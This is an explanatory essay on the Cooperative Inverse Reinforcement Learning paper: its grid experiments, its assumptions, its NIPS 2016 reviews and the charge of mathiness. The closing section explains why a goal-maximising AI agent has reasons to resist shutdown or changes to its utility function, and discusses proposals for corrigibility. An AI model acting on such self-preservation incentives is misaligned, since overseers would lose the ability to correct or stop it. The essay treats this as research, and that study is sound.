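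In an invented example, one good place is worth 1 per step and another is worth 0.9. Over six steps, an expert who starts at the better place stays there and earns 6, with feature counts of (6,0). A tour that spends three steps at the first place, one on the way and two at the second earns 4.8, with counts of (3,2). If (3,2) is also the average mixture that the true θ would produce, the expert's route has a squared distance of 9 + 4 = 13 from that target, and the tour has a distance of 0. The rule therefore selects the tour when 13η is greater than 1.2, which means η is above about 0.09.

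The squared distance is a stand-in for *regret*, which is what the human cares about. Regret is the difference between the reward the robot would collect if it knew θ and the reward it collects with the θ it has inferred. Computing it for every candidate route would take a lot of computation. The route with the closest feature counts isn't guaranteed to have the lowest regret, so we need experiments to test how well the approximation works.

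### The experiments on a grid

In the paper's experiments, the human steers the robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, starting from the middle. The robot then starts again from a random square and steers itself. On each turn, whoever is steering can move the robot one step north, south, east or west, or keep it in place. Although the human and the robot have the same actions, the lesson still differs from the job because the robot may start somewhere else.

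The features are smooth bumps centred on points that both players know, and each bump has a weight between −1 and 1. The robot learns the weights with *maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. In this method, a route's probability increases exponentially with the reward it earns. The "human" is a program. In one condition it demonstrates like an expert, and in the other it follows the rule for instructive demonstrations, with an η that the researchers fixed beforehand by cross-validation. They tested both conditions on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, once with 3 features and once with 10.

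They measured the result in three ways, and lower numbers are better on each. The main measure was the robot's regret. The second was the KL divergence between the routes that the inferred and true weights would produce, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The third was the distance between the inferred and true rewards. The instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his dissertation.

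| | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 features, instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 features, expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 features, instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The averages are more informative than the F statistics. An F statistic compares the effect of a condition with the leftover variation, and in a simulation, drawing more samples can make almost any real difference significant. Instructive demonstrations reduce regret by about 98 per cent with 3 features and about 73 per cent with 10. With 10 features, however, the inferred rewards are only 13 per cent closer to the true ones. The robot learned to behave much better while remaining quite wrong about the reward function as a whole, which is possible because regret counts only errors that change what the robot does.

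The paper illustrates the difference with a map that has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the maximum is. The instructive demonstration visits both areas, which helps a robot that starts at a random point because the second area may be nearer. Another reviewer wondered whether the advantage came from showing only one route. It may well be smaller with several routes, because an expert who started from different squares would sometimes end up in the second area too.

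None of the three measures counts the reward that the human gives up during the demonstration. Theorem 3 is about the total reward over both phases, whereas the experiments measure how well the robot has learned. They show that the robot learns better from the instructive routes. Showing that the human should prefer those routes overall would also require subtracting the reward the human gives up by demonstrating them.

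A follow-up experiment varied λ, the parameter of the Boltzmann-rational human that sets how rational the robot expects the human to be, applied here to whole routes. At λ = 0, the robot treats the demonstration as random and learns nothing. At very high values, it expects perfectly optimal behaviour, and since many values of θ have the same optimal route, the human cannot show the robot which of them is true. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. A robot that allows for some error considers a wider range of routes possible, which gives the human more ways to distinguish one θ from another. So even if the human planned perfectly, the robot would do better to allow for some error.

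### What a simulated human can show

The human in these experiments is a program with an unusual amount of information. It has the exact weights in its own θ, the locations of the features, and a rule designed for the robot's learning method. The experiments can show that better demonstrations exist and how much they would help a standard IRL robot under these conditions, but not that people would come up with them. The first reviewer complained about the lack of real data.

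Ho, Littman and colleagues published some evidence from people the same year, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). They ran two online experiments with 60 participants each, in which some participants did a task and others had to show it to a partner. In the first experiment, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but people who were showing still tended to choose routes that revealed it early. For the two goals where the route could do this, they chose such a route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task.

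The second experiment is closer to CIRL. Coloured tiles were either safe or lost the player two points, and the demonstrators knew which were which. The showing group earned a bonus based on the points another person would win after watching them, so they had a stake in the learner's success, much like the human in CIRL. They walked over more kinds of safe tile than the other group and went back and forth across the boundaries between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the true rewards better overall from the showing group's routes.

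This supports the prediction that people will depart from expert behaviour when they know that someone is learning from them, and that an ordinary IRL robot benefits when they do. It supports the sacrifice in Theorem 3 less strongly. People lost no points by walking over safe tiles, and the two groups won about the same number of points, so these teachers were mostly choosing among routes that were equally good for them.

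A robot designed to expect teaching works in simulation, but *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) reports that with real people, a robot that took demonstrations literally did better than one that assumed teaching, even when the people were trying to teach. Real teachers behaved differently from the simulated ones, and this difference hurt the performance of the robot that assumed teaching more.

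## Which assumptions do the proofs depend on?

The robot that expected to be taught did poorly with real people because it relied on an assumption about their behavior. The CIRL game makes at least seven such assumptions. Some are essential to the proofs and others mainly keep the model simple, but each leaves out part of the informal problem.

A broken assumption matters more for some theorems than for others. Theorem 1 covers every CIRL game, so it could be false under a looser definition that adds games. Theorem 3 is true as long as at least one apprenticeship game gives the human a reason to depart from the expert's policy. The paperclip workshop is such a game, so adding other games can't make Theorem 3 false.

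An assumption can also be false in practice without invalidating any proof. The game draws θ from Θ, so the true θ is in Θ by definition. If no θ in Θ represents a real person's reward function, the theorems are still true, but they don't apply to that person's situation.

| Assumption | Role in the proofs | What happens without it | What it leaves out of the informal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller fixes Θ in advance, and it contains the true θ | True by definition; the size claim in Theorem 1 also needs Θ to be finite | The theorems hold, but for a different game | Finding out which things matter to people |
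| Both players know the prior P₀ | Corollary 1, where the human works out the robot's belief | The robot has private information too | Guessing what a machine already takes for granted |
| The human observes θ exactly | Theorem 1 | The human's private information can grow at every step | People who don't know what they want |
| θ never changes | Theorem 2; a convenience in Theorem 1 | The average that the robot should maximise changes over time | Changes of mind |
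| There is one human | A convenience, if everyone shares one reward | With conflicting rewards, the players no longer have identical payoffs | Whose values count |
| Both players see the state and each other's actions | Theorem 1 | The hidden state has to include what each player saw alone | Machines that act faster than people can follow |
| The human plays their part of the optimal pair | None in the reduction to a POMDP, but the robot's half of the pair is optimal only if it holds | The robot's half may be a poor policy | Bad teachers |

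### The set of possible rewards

Theorem 1 reduces a CIRL game to a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. This count indicates how hard the game is only if Θ is finite, and Θ is infinite in both of the examples that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. In the workshop example, θ can be any number between 0 and 1, and in the grid example, it is a list of 3 or 10 weights, each between −1 and 1. Even when Θ is infinite, the robot needs to remember only its belief.

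The workshop is easy for other reasons, since two thresholds describe the human's whole rule and the robot needs only the mean of θ. Rounding each of the grid's 10 weights to −1, 0 or 1 would make Θ finite, with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 members. But a rule assigns one of the human's 5 possible moves to each member, so the coordinator would have to choose at every step from 5⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹ rules, a number with 41,274 digits.

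Definition 1 takes Θ and the prior as given. When Filan asked where the prior should come from, Hadfield-Menell said it depends on the purpose. A company with many users could estimate it from data. Someone studying worst cases should allow the broadest possible set of reward functions and look for systems that do well across the whole set. He also mentioned work by Rohin Shah that gets prior information from the state of the world when the robot is switched on, assuming that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. He thought it would take at least a couple of PhD theses to work out which reward functions evolutionary pressures tend to produce.

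Hadfield-Menell had come to think that much of the difficulty lies in choosing the set of possible reward functions, and in particular the features they can depend on. Filan explained that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that rules out the truth. With the Boltzmann-rational coffee drinker at λ = 1, one cup multiplies the odds on coffee by about 2.7, which more than makes up for a factor of two. If the prior probability is zero, it stays at zero after any number of cups, and the robot can become confidently wrong. Hadfield-Menell's example was Facebook, which has features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it. Companies take a long time to discover such a gap, and longer to find a way to measure what was missing.

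The choice of prior is easier for a narrow job. Hadfield-Menell imagined a robot that can only help design computer chips, with a prior built on perhaps ten metrics that matter for chips. Nobody has such a list for a machine that can act almost anywhere, the case that worried Wiener.

### A prior that both players know

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that both players know P₀, the probability distribution over θ. In the paper's published reviews from NIPS 2016, a machine learning conference, one reviewer found this strange and suggested reading P₀ simply as the robot's prior belief. This works for the robot, but the human also needs to know P₀, because the human's policy in Corollary 1 depends on the robot's current belief, which the human can work out only by knowing the robot's prior.

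Suppose the robot in the workshop starts with a uniform prior for θ between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of between 0 and 1. If it expects an expert and sees two staples, it believes that θ is between 0.4 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.45. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 49.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. By symmetry it does the same after seeing two paperclips, so it makes the same batch whatever the human shows it. A human with θ = 0.49 who thinks the robot started with the wider prior will give up 0.02 to teach it, but this won't change what the robot makes.

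The loss is trivial here, but the human could not have avoided it without knowing the robot's prior. If that prior is private, the coordinator must also give the robot a rule instead of an action, and the hidden state must include the prior.

### A human who knows θ, and a θ that stays the same

The saving in Theorem 1 depends on the human learning θ once, exactly, at the start, so that their private information is a single member of Θ. Someone who learns what they like by trying things has a private record of experiences that keeps growing. If each experience is either good or bad, there are more than a million possible records after 20 experiences, and the coordinator's rule must give an action for every one. A short summary of the record, such as the number of good experiences, is sometimes enough, but such a summary isn't guaranteed to exist in general.

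CIRL assumes that the human knows the reward for every state and action. When we say that nobody can write down what humans value, we may mean that people know what they value but can't express it, or that they don't fully know. CIRL covers only the first case. King Midas is an example of the second, because he had evidently not considered that his wish would turn his food to gold.

Theorem 1 would still hold if θ changed at random from step to step, as long as the probabilities were known and depended only on θ's current value, and the human always saw that value. For any fixed robot policy, the human's best action would then depend only on the public history and the current θ. The coordinator could therefore ignore past values of θ and still find an optimal policy pair, with the same |S| · |Θ| hidden states.

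Theorem 2 does use the assumption, because its proof relies on the robot's belief staying fixed during deployment. Suppose the workshop robot makes a batch every day after a lesson that left it with a mean estimate of 1/6. Before each batch, there is a one in ten chance that the person's taste jumps to a new value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On day t the mean is

$$\bar\theta_t=\tfrac12-\tfrac13(0.9)^t.$$

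Ninety staples are the best batch while the mean is below 4/9, which is the case for the first 17 days. From day 18 the robot should make 50 of each, although it has observed nothing new. It still maximises an average reward, but it has to recalculate the average every day.

When Filan asked how realistic it is that a person observes a fixed θ, Hadfield-Menell said that it depends on what θ stands for. It could be something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, which describes what we would really want a system to do in general. That might well be fixed, but it is doubtful that anyone observes it, and its connection with behaviour could be extremely complicated. Or θ could be closer to how someone feels from day to day. People's behaviour is a better guide to those feelings, but they certainly change. It is hard to find a reading of θ that makes it both fixed and observed.

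### One person, in full view

The assumption that there is only one human is mostly a convenience. If ten people share a reward function and each knows a different part of θ, a coordinator can give each of them a rule to follow, and the main drawback is a larger game. But if they want different things, someone who slightly prefers paperclips may gain by acting as if they cared about nothing else, so the robot can no longer assume that people are trying to inform it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest an extension in which the robot maximises the collective utility of a group with competing objectives. They compare this to mechanism design, in which economists look for rules that give self-interested people a reason to reveal what they want.

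The proof depends more on shared observation. The method of Nayyar and colleagues also applies when the controllers share only part of their histories, so a coordinator is still possible if the robot has a private camera. But the hidden state would have to include each player's private observations, and the reduction in complexity relative to a general Dec-POMDP would shrink or disappear.

CIRL assumes that the human sees every state and every robot action, and acts at every step. This assumes away Wiener's worry about machines that are too fast for people to stop in time.

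### What the optimal pair asks of the human

Theorem 3 drops the assumption that the human acts as an isolated expert, who only has to do the task well. However, the human in an optimal policy pair also has to track the robot's belief after every move, know how the robot will act on each belief, and choose the action that leads to the most total reward. Malik and colleagues point out that the robot's policy in such a pair is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action.

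The kitchen example shows how peculiar the human's part can be. In one optimal solution, the robot starts with meat, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing serves only as a signal, and it doesn't delay the sandwich because the two players can add both units of bread in the next round. But starting with bread would also complete the sandwich in two rounds, and it seems more natural. A robot that follows the first solution exactly gives bread a probability of zero under both recipes, so if someone does start with bread, Bayes' rule makes it divide zero by zero.

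Malik and colleagues also simulated different humans in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The results depended more on whether the human took the robot into account than on whether the human made mistakes. When the human took the robot into account, the pair made the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the human chose noisily. When the human ignored the robot, the rate fell to about 70 per cent for a human who chose perfectly and about 40 per cent for a noisy one.

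A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to decide which mistake is safer. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* gives a short proof for any game with a shared payoff U. Let H₀ be a literal human, who simply does the task, and R₀ the best response to H₀. Let H₁ be a human who teaches, and so does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. Write U₁₀ for the payoff when H₁ plays with R₀, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

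$$U_{11}\ge U_{10}\ge U_{00}\ge U_{01}.$$

The outer two inequalities hold because R₁ and R₀ are best responses, and the middle one holds because H₁ improves on H₀. A robot that expects teaching is therefore in both the best pair and the worst. In the kitchen example, if the robot expects only people who want a sandwich to start with bread, and someone who wants soup ignores the robot and starts with bread, the robot wrongly becomes certain that they want a sandwich.

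The same paper tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in their experiment with coloured tiles. The literal robot did better with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason for its lead may be that people vary, since the teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. Simulating this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent. That drop is too small to explain the robot's results with real people, so people must also depart from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help. The paper warns that designers who avoid the problem of specifying objectives may then face the equally hard problem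 of specifying how humans behave.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that equilibria in CIRL need careful thought. He saw their main value in showing the limits of communication. If the robot is still uncertain about θ when both players do as well as possible, better teaching won't help, and the robot needs more interaction before anyone deploys it. In the workshop example's equilibrium, the robot is still left with a range of possible values for θ after the human makes one paperclip and one staple.

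### Typing in the reward function

A human who knows θ exactly may have no reason to teach by example. Filan observed that if the human can type on a keyboard, there is at least one equilibrium in which they write down their reward function and let the robot do everything from then on, which he found "kind of scary".

Definition 1 allows the human to type θ to the robot. If there are 1,024 equally likely values of θ, ten keystrokes of 0 or 1 are enough to pick out the right one. When typing carries no penalty, no demonstration could teach the robot more. A modeller therefore has to add the difficulty of writing down human values to the game by restricting the human's actions, as Malik and colleagues do when they don't let the cook name the recipe. Hadfield-Menell attributed the real difficulty to people's cognitive limits. To specify a system fully, you would have to consider every situation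 it might meet, and he said he could not imagine truly strange ones.

He accepted the typed reward function as an example of what he called a communication equilibrium. Such codes can carry a huge amount of information about what someone wants, but if the robot decodes a message differently from how the human encoded it, there is no limit on how bad the result can be. With many codes, a small change would make the robot minimise the human's reward. Suppose the human in the workshop types θ as a ten-digit binary number, and the robot swaps the meanings of 0 and 1, so it reads θ as 1 − θ. A person with θ near 0.1 wants ninety staples, worth about 81 to them, but gets ninety paperclips, worth about 9.

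Demonstrations carry less information, but they require only that people can do roughly what they want, and serious mistakes tend to be rarer than minor ones. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational human with λ = 3 is teaching a workshop robot that expects an expert. If θ = 0.49, the human makes two paperclips by mistake about 31 per cent of the time, and the robot's batch is then worth only 1.8 less to them than ninety staples would have been. If θ = 0.1, the same mistake makes the batch worth 72 less, but it happens less than 1 per cent of the time. With the reversed code, a person with θ = 0.1 loses 72 every time.

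The human can send a code through movements alone, without a keyboard. Hadfield-Menell described a person in a maze who doesn't care about the training run and encodes their preferences in binary, using left and right as 0 and 1. There are many ways to turn preferences into binary, so the person has exchanged a preference specification problem for what Hadfield-Menell called a "preference specification specification problem", and he wasn't sure this left them much better off. The human and the robot have to agree on a code before play begins, and Definition 1 gives them no way to do so.

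The person and the robot might instead settle on one by adapting to each other during play. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note, extends CIRL to worlds the players can only partly observe. It gives conditions under which their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but describes those conditions as "arguably very strong". Even if their policies converged, the players might not understand each other. In the lava example, a person who picks routes at random and a robot that ignores the person's choices are also in equilibrium.

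## How did the paper pass peer review at a machine learning conference?

Some doubts about CIRL's assumptions go back to the paper's peer reviewers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted it to the 2016 NIPS conference (now called NeurIPS), which later published four anonymous reviews. The abstract offers a formal definition of the value alignment problem, but the reviewers treated the paper as work on how robots can learn from demonstrations, and none of them used the phrase "value alignment".

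### Who decided, and on what grounds

NIPS received 2,425 submissions in 2016 and accepted 568 of them (about 23 per cent). *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes how papers were chosen. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, and a 3 meant "poster level", or roughly the top 30 per cent. Area chairs, senior researchers who each handled 20 to 30 submissions, then decided in pairs which papers to accept. The conference gave 45 of the accepted papers a talk and the rest a poster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got a poster, filed under preference learning, game theory and econometrics, and active learning.

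Under these criteria, reviewers did not have to judge whether a formal definition fits the informal problem it is named after. A reviewer could have raised this question under potential impact, but could also have given the paper a good score for a useful model of robot learning without considering it.

All four reviewers rated their confidence at 2 out of 3, meaning they had read everything and understood it reasonably well. The top rating was for experts in the area. The review was double-blind, so the conference didn't tell the reviewers that one of the authors had co-written the standard textbook on AI. The area chairs did know who the authors were.

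NIPS published the reviews without the scores, the authors' reply or the area chairs' reasons. It also assigned six reviewers to most papers, so the four published reviews may not be all of them. The missing reply probably matters less than the missing reasons, since Shah and colleagues found that scores changed little after authors replied. They also mention a NIPS 2014 experiment that found high disagreement among reviewers, which suggests that luck plays some part in any single acceptance. The reviews are therefore much better evidence of what these four reviewers noticed than of why the paper was accepted.

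### What the reviewers thought the paper was about

Reviewer 1 described CIRL as a model for "learning from demonstration problems" and thought its key contribution was showing that instructive demonstrations work better than expert ones. Reviewer 4 saw it as a game model for cooperative learning between a human and a robot. Reviewer 2 liked the single framework for inverse reinforcement learning and optimal teaching, and the insight that a person who knows the robot is running IRL may do better not to demonstrate the optimal policy. Reviewer 3 also highlighted the human's reason to sacrifice immediate reward, and thought the model could have practical impact.

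These descriptions are all fair to most of the paper, but they leave out most of its first page. The June 2016 preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues opens with Wiener's warning, King Midas and the vacuum robot. It then cites *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, on why the problem matters in the long term, and mentions self-driving cars and personal assistants to show why it matters in the short term. The reviewers probably saw nearly the same text, because several of the typos Reviewer 2 listed are still in the June version, including a garbled name in the bibliography.

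Only Reviewer 3 mentioned any of this material, and only to suggest explaining the King Midas analogy for readers who might not know it. This reviewer also asked for a motivating example long before page 6, where the first one appeared, and for some important real-world scenarios that the game represents. The other reviewers may have been uninterested in the long-term worry, or may have treated it as the kind of thing people write in introductions. Nothing in the reviews suggests that they were hostile to it.

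The reviews also show signs of hurried reading. Reviewer 1 refers to a "coffee supplier counter example", apparently mixing up the office supplies in the workshop with the coffee in the introduction. Reviewer 4 lists it as a weakness of the paper that demonstration-by-expert is a strong assumption that may not hold in practice, because the human's reward depends on how well the robot learns. This is more or less the paper's own argument against the assumption.

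### Were the complaints about the theory right?

None of the reviewers was impressed by the theorems. Reviewer 2 found the results "quite straightforward" and the proofs "a bit hand wavy", and Reviewer 3 thought the results "did not seem particularly deep". Reviewer 4 doubted the paper's technical quality and novelty, and called the proof of Theorem 1 either wrong or unclear and the proof of Theorem 3 mathematically unsound.

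The charge that the results are straightforward seems fair, since the first two theorems adapt known results and the third takes only a single example to prove. But the first theorem was still useful, since Malik and colleagues later built a faster algorithm on it.

The charge that the proofs are wrong is mistaken. Reviewer 4 objected to Theorem 1, but the robot can work out the human's rule without knowing θ. Reviewer 4 gave no details about Theorem 3, but parts of its proof might annoy a careful reader. The appendix gives the human's two thresholds and says only that they are "straightforward" to derive. They are correct, but the reader has to derive them. The main text also says that the appendix proves the theorem by computing the optimal equilibrium of the example, but the appendix only computes the human's best response to one particular robot. The new pair of policies is an equilibrium,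 but proving this also requires checking that the robot wouldn't want to change its policy in return, which the appendix doesn't do.

Reviewer 2 found two smaller problems of this kind. In the paper's formula, a policy takes a history of action pairs, each followed by the resulting state. This leaves out the starting state, so read strictly, both players choose their first action without seeing the state of the world. The paper also describes the reduced problem inconsistently. In the proof of Theorem 1, the hidden state consists of the world state and θ. In the passage on computing demonstrations, the state also includes the robot's belief, yet the paper cites Theorem 1 as if the problem were the same. This second problem is easier because the robot's policy is fixed and only the human has to plan. The human knows the world state, θ and the robot's belief, so nothing is hidden and the problem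 is an ordinary, though very large, MDP.

Reviewer 3 raised the deeper issue that games can have several Nash equilibria with different values for the players. The reviewer asked why an equilibrium is the right solution concept at all, and wanted more than a footnote on the possibility of several optimal policies. This was a good question, because in the lava example two players can be stuck in an equilibrium worth 0 when another is worth 1. The example also makes Reviewer 2's suggestion that "Nash equilibrium" is the wrong term for a cooperative game less convincing, because even when both players want the same thing, each has to choose a policy without controlling the other's.

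### What changed between the preprint and the published version

The June text gives the results of the grid experiment as a table of averages, without significance tests, and describes the gap in regret between the two kinds of demonstration as "especially large" with 10 features. The table doesn't really support this, since the gap is 11.8 with 10 features and 11.1 with 3, and is smaller with 10 relative to the expert's regret. The published version adds significance tests and a second experiment that varies how rational the robot expects the human to be.

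The published paper is also more candid than the June version about the biggest gap between its theorem and a usable robot. The June version said that programming both players to follow a joint policy "may not be feasible in reality", while the published version calls this "clearly infeasible".

None of the four reviewers asked for these changes. Their more demanding request was for data from real people, and Reviewer 1 thought real results were important to show that CIRL works in practice. The published experiments still use a simulated human, so the conference evidently accepted the paper even though it did not meet this reviewer's main condition.

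### Something to assess

Even if the theorems didn't impress anyone and the experiment was a simulation, the paper gave reviewers several things they knew how to assess.

| Part of the paper | What a reviewer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Links to IRL, optimal teaching and economics | Reviewer 3 called the discussion of related work very comprehensive, and Reviewer 4 agreed that it placed the approach among existing ones |
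| Definition 1 | Reviewer 2 asked why both players should know the prior over θ |
| Three theorems | Reviewer 4 looked for errors in the proofs |
| Expert demonstration as a baseline | Reviewer 3 found the improvement over it quite significant |
| An experiment on a grid | Reviewer 2 asked whether the result came from showing only one route |

You can't ask such questions about the King Midas story, because a reader can agree or disagree that people misstate their wishes, but the story has no prior or baseline to examine. Reviewer 1 asked another question of this kind, whether the result depended on unequal action sets, and it led directly to a condition that Theorem 3 needs.

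The link to IRL was probably the most valuable of these. It gave the paper an established method with a known assumption, and a way to show that dropping the assumption improves results. Without this comparison, the paper would have had to persuade reviewers that the game mattered by itself. Reviewer 3 came close to saying this when they wrote that the paper's main value depends on how realistic and important the model is.

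Another paper on AI safety, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), reached publication by a different route. It is about how to build a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. In a 2014 blog post, *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four authors worked, announced that a workshop on AI and ethics had accepted the paper. The workshop was part of the 2015 meeting of AAAI, a large general conference on AI. The paper's abstract describes an analysis of several proposals, none of which had been shown to meet all the authors' requirements, and ends by calling the problem "wide-open". It mentions no experiment and no earlier method that the paper improves on.

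*Corrigibility* may never have been submitted to a main conference, so we can't infer that one rejected it or would have done so. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a later paper on the same property with a more conventional form, did get into a main conference, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It presents a method for constructing goals that allow updates, and tests it in simple navigation puzzles and on language models that write code. Other formal work on corrigibility still appears at workshops. For example, Nayebi (2026) restated the requirements from *Corrigibility* in a paper at an AAAI workshop on machine ethics. These few cases fit the idea that a method and an experiment help a paper get into a main conference, but the field's attitude to safety may also have changed a lot in the eleven years since *Corrigibility*.

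The mix of venues was similar at NIPS 2016. Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers relevant to long-term safety in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a round-up published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Only two were in the main conference: CIRL and a paper on exploring an unknown environment without getting into irreversible situations. The other four were at workshops, including a poster on off switches by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell that used a variant of CIRL. Krakovna noted that most of the six involved IRL and hoped for more varied safety research the next year.

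In her one-sentence summary of CIRL, she writes that the paper "addresses the value alignment problem" by using instructive demonstrations to teach the agent about the human's reward function. The part about demonstrations could have come from one of the reviews, but the reviewers had left out value alignment. She already cared about that problem and put it back in.

### The motivation that stayed out

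In his 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said CIRL makes it possible to formalise the limits of intentional communication about our goals. Filan replied that he hadn't got this from the paper. Hadfield-Menell agreed that it might not be there, and said it was probably one of the motivations for the paper that were "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

The authors didn't hide their concern about AI risk from reviewers, since the paper's introduction opens with Wiener's warning. The remark is about a more specific idea, which he went on to explain. A system needs *objective information* about how the world will respond to its actions, and *normative information* about how to value the possible outcomes. People's cognitive limits restrict how much normative information they can supply. So a system should restrain itself in some respects, such as how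 quickly it changes the world, according to how much it knows about people's goals.

None of this is in the three theorems, and the human in Definition 1 has no cognitive limits. Publishing the idea as a result would have required a model of those limits and a theorem or experiment about them. Reviewers in 2015 might have disliked the topic, or the idea might not yet have been precise enough for them to judge. Hadfield-Menell didn't say which he meant. He was also speaking in passing, several years later, about reviews he had expected rather than received. The published reviews don't settle the matter, because the reviewers never saw that argument.

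### Did the mathematics lend weight to a claim it doesn't prove?

So far, this looks like a case for formalisation. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" turned a worry about value alignment into a game, and reviewers who showed no interest in the worry found real gaps in the game. A less flattering explanation for its acceptance is that the paper used mathematics to make an informal claim look more solid than it was.

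Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call this *mathiness*. They take the term from the economist Paul Romer, who criticized mathematical writing that leaves "ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". One form is the *spurious theorem*, which makes a paper look authoritative without supporting its main claims. Their best-known example is in the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. The paper is mainly about non-convex problems, but its convergence theorem covers only convex ones, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD an experienced colleague told him a paper of his needed more equations, which the colleague meant as a description of how reviewing works, not an endorsement of it.

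The theorems about CIRL aren't spurious in this sense. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. Theorem 1 helped Malik and colleagues get a system to work. Theorem 3 goes with the prediction that people will depart from expert behaviour when they are teaching, and Ho and colleagues found that they do. The notation is also clean, because every symbol in Definition 1 stands for something you can write down and compute with, at least in a small example. By contrast, Lipton and Steinhardt criticise Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the CIRL paper cites for its long-term stakes, for an equation that treats intelligence and optimisation power as if each were a single measurable quantity.

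Three of the four reviewers thought the theory was thin or flawed, and the two who said most in the paper's favour liked the model. So the theorems didn't win the reviewers over, though Lipton and Steinhardt worry that inexperienced reviewers are more easily fooled by spurious ones. If the mathematics helped, it was probably because the reviewers expected a paper to include some. Reviewer 3 noted that the paper has both a theoretical and an experimental evaluation, just before saying that the theory isn't deep.

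The overstatements are in the sentences around the theorems. The abstract says the paper proves that "optimality in isolation is suboptimal in CIRL", which sounds like a claim about every CIRL game, but Theorem 3 proves it only for some of them. Right after Theorem 3, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" says that we should expect experienced users to give demonstrations optimised for fast learning. Reviewer 2 commented that this remark did not seem "really related to what precedes it". The reviewer was right, because a calculation about paperclips can show that a perfectly informed human has a reason to teach, but not what experienced users will do.

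The biggest leap in the June text is its last sentence, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues return to Wiener and recommend that we "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". The paper has no theorem about convergence to the right purpose, and even in its small workshop example the robot can be left unsure of θ. The sentence is fine as a hope for future research, but it ends a paper with three theorems, so a reader in a hurry could easily take it for a summary of them.

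The paper also claims to have defined the value alignment problem. Lipton and Steinhardt warn about *suggestive definitions*, in which a technical term is appealing because of its ordinary meaning. Their examples include techniques named "curiosity" and "fear". The "fear" example comes from a paper that Lipton co-wrote, which is also one of Krakovna's six highlights. They add that redefining an unsolved task as something easier can conceal a field's lack of progress. "Reading comprehension", for instance, has come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets.

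If the value alignment problem is a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, then anyone who computes an optimal policy pair has solved it, even though the game assumes that the human knows their own reward function exactly and that the robot is built to maximise it. No theorem about the game can show that these assumptions are right, and none of the reviewers discussed whether they capture the problem described in the paper's abstract. This may be partly because of the usual format of machine learning papers. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that a typical paper takes a problem, offers an algorithm or analysis, and reports experiments. They think this isn't enough when the validity of the problem is in question, and they want conferences to make room for critical writing about it.

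In its defence, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is open about much of what it leaves undone, and concedes that finding an optimal policy pair does not solve the game. Lipton and Steinhardt also allow that strict standards can keep out original ideas, and would rather see such an idea published in breach of their advice than not at all. The charge of mathiness therefore has some force against the abstract, the remark about users and the closing sentence, but very little against the theorems. The paper could have claimed to define only one part of the value alignment problem without changing any of its proofs.

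## Does uncertainty about the reward make a robot accept correction?

Definition 1 has no off switch, so it leaves open whether a CIRL robot would let people correct it. Soares and colleagues had already looked for a way to make an ordinary goal-directed machine leave its shutdown button alone, but had not found a satisfactory one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) added a switch to the CIRL framework and proved that a robot can have a reason to keep the switch working if it is uncertain about the reward. The main objection is that the robot loses this reason once it has learned enough about its goal, and perhaps as soon as it expects to.

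### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues start with an agent that maximises the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome and plays the same role here as a reward function. Almost any such agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it usually achieves its goals better if it keeps running. It has a similar reason to stop its programmers from editing the function, because a future version with different goals would serve its current goals poorly.

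Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written U_N, a first attempt at their own goals that may contain mistakes, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function U that gives the agent reason to

1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. never prevent a press,
3. never cause one,
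4. build other machines only if those machines also obey the button, and
5. otherwise maximise U_N.

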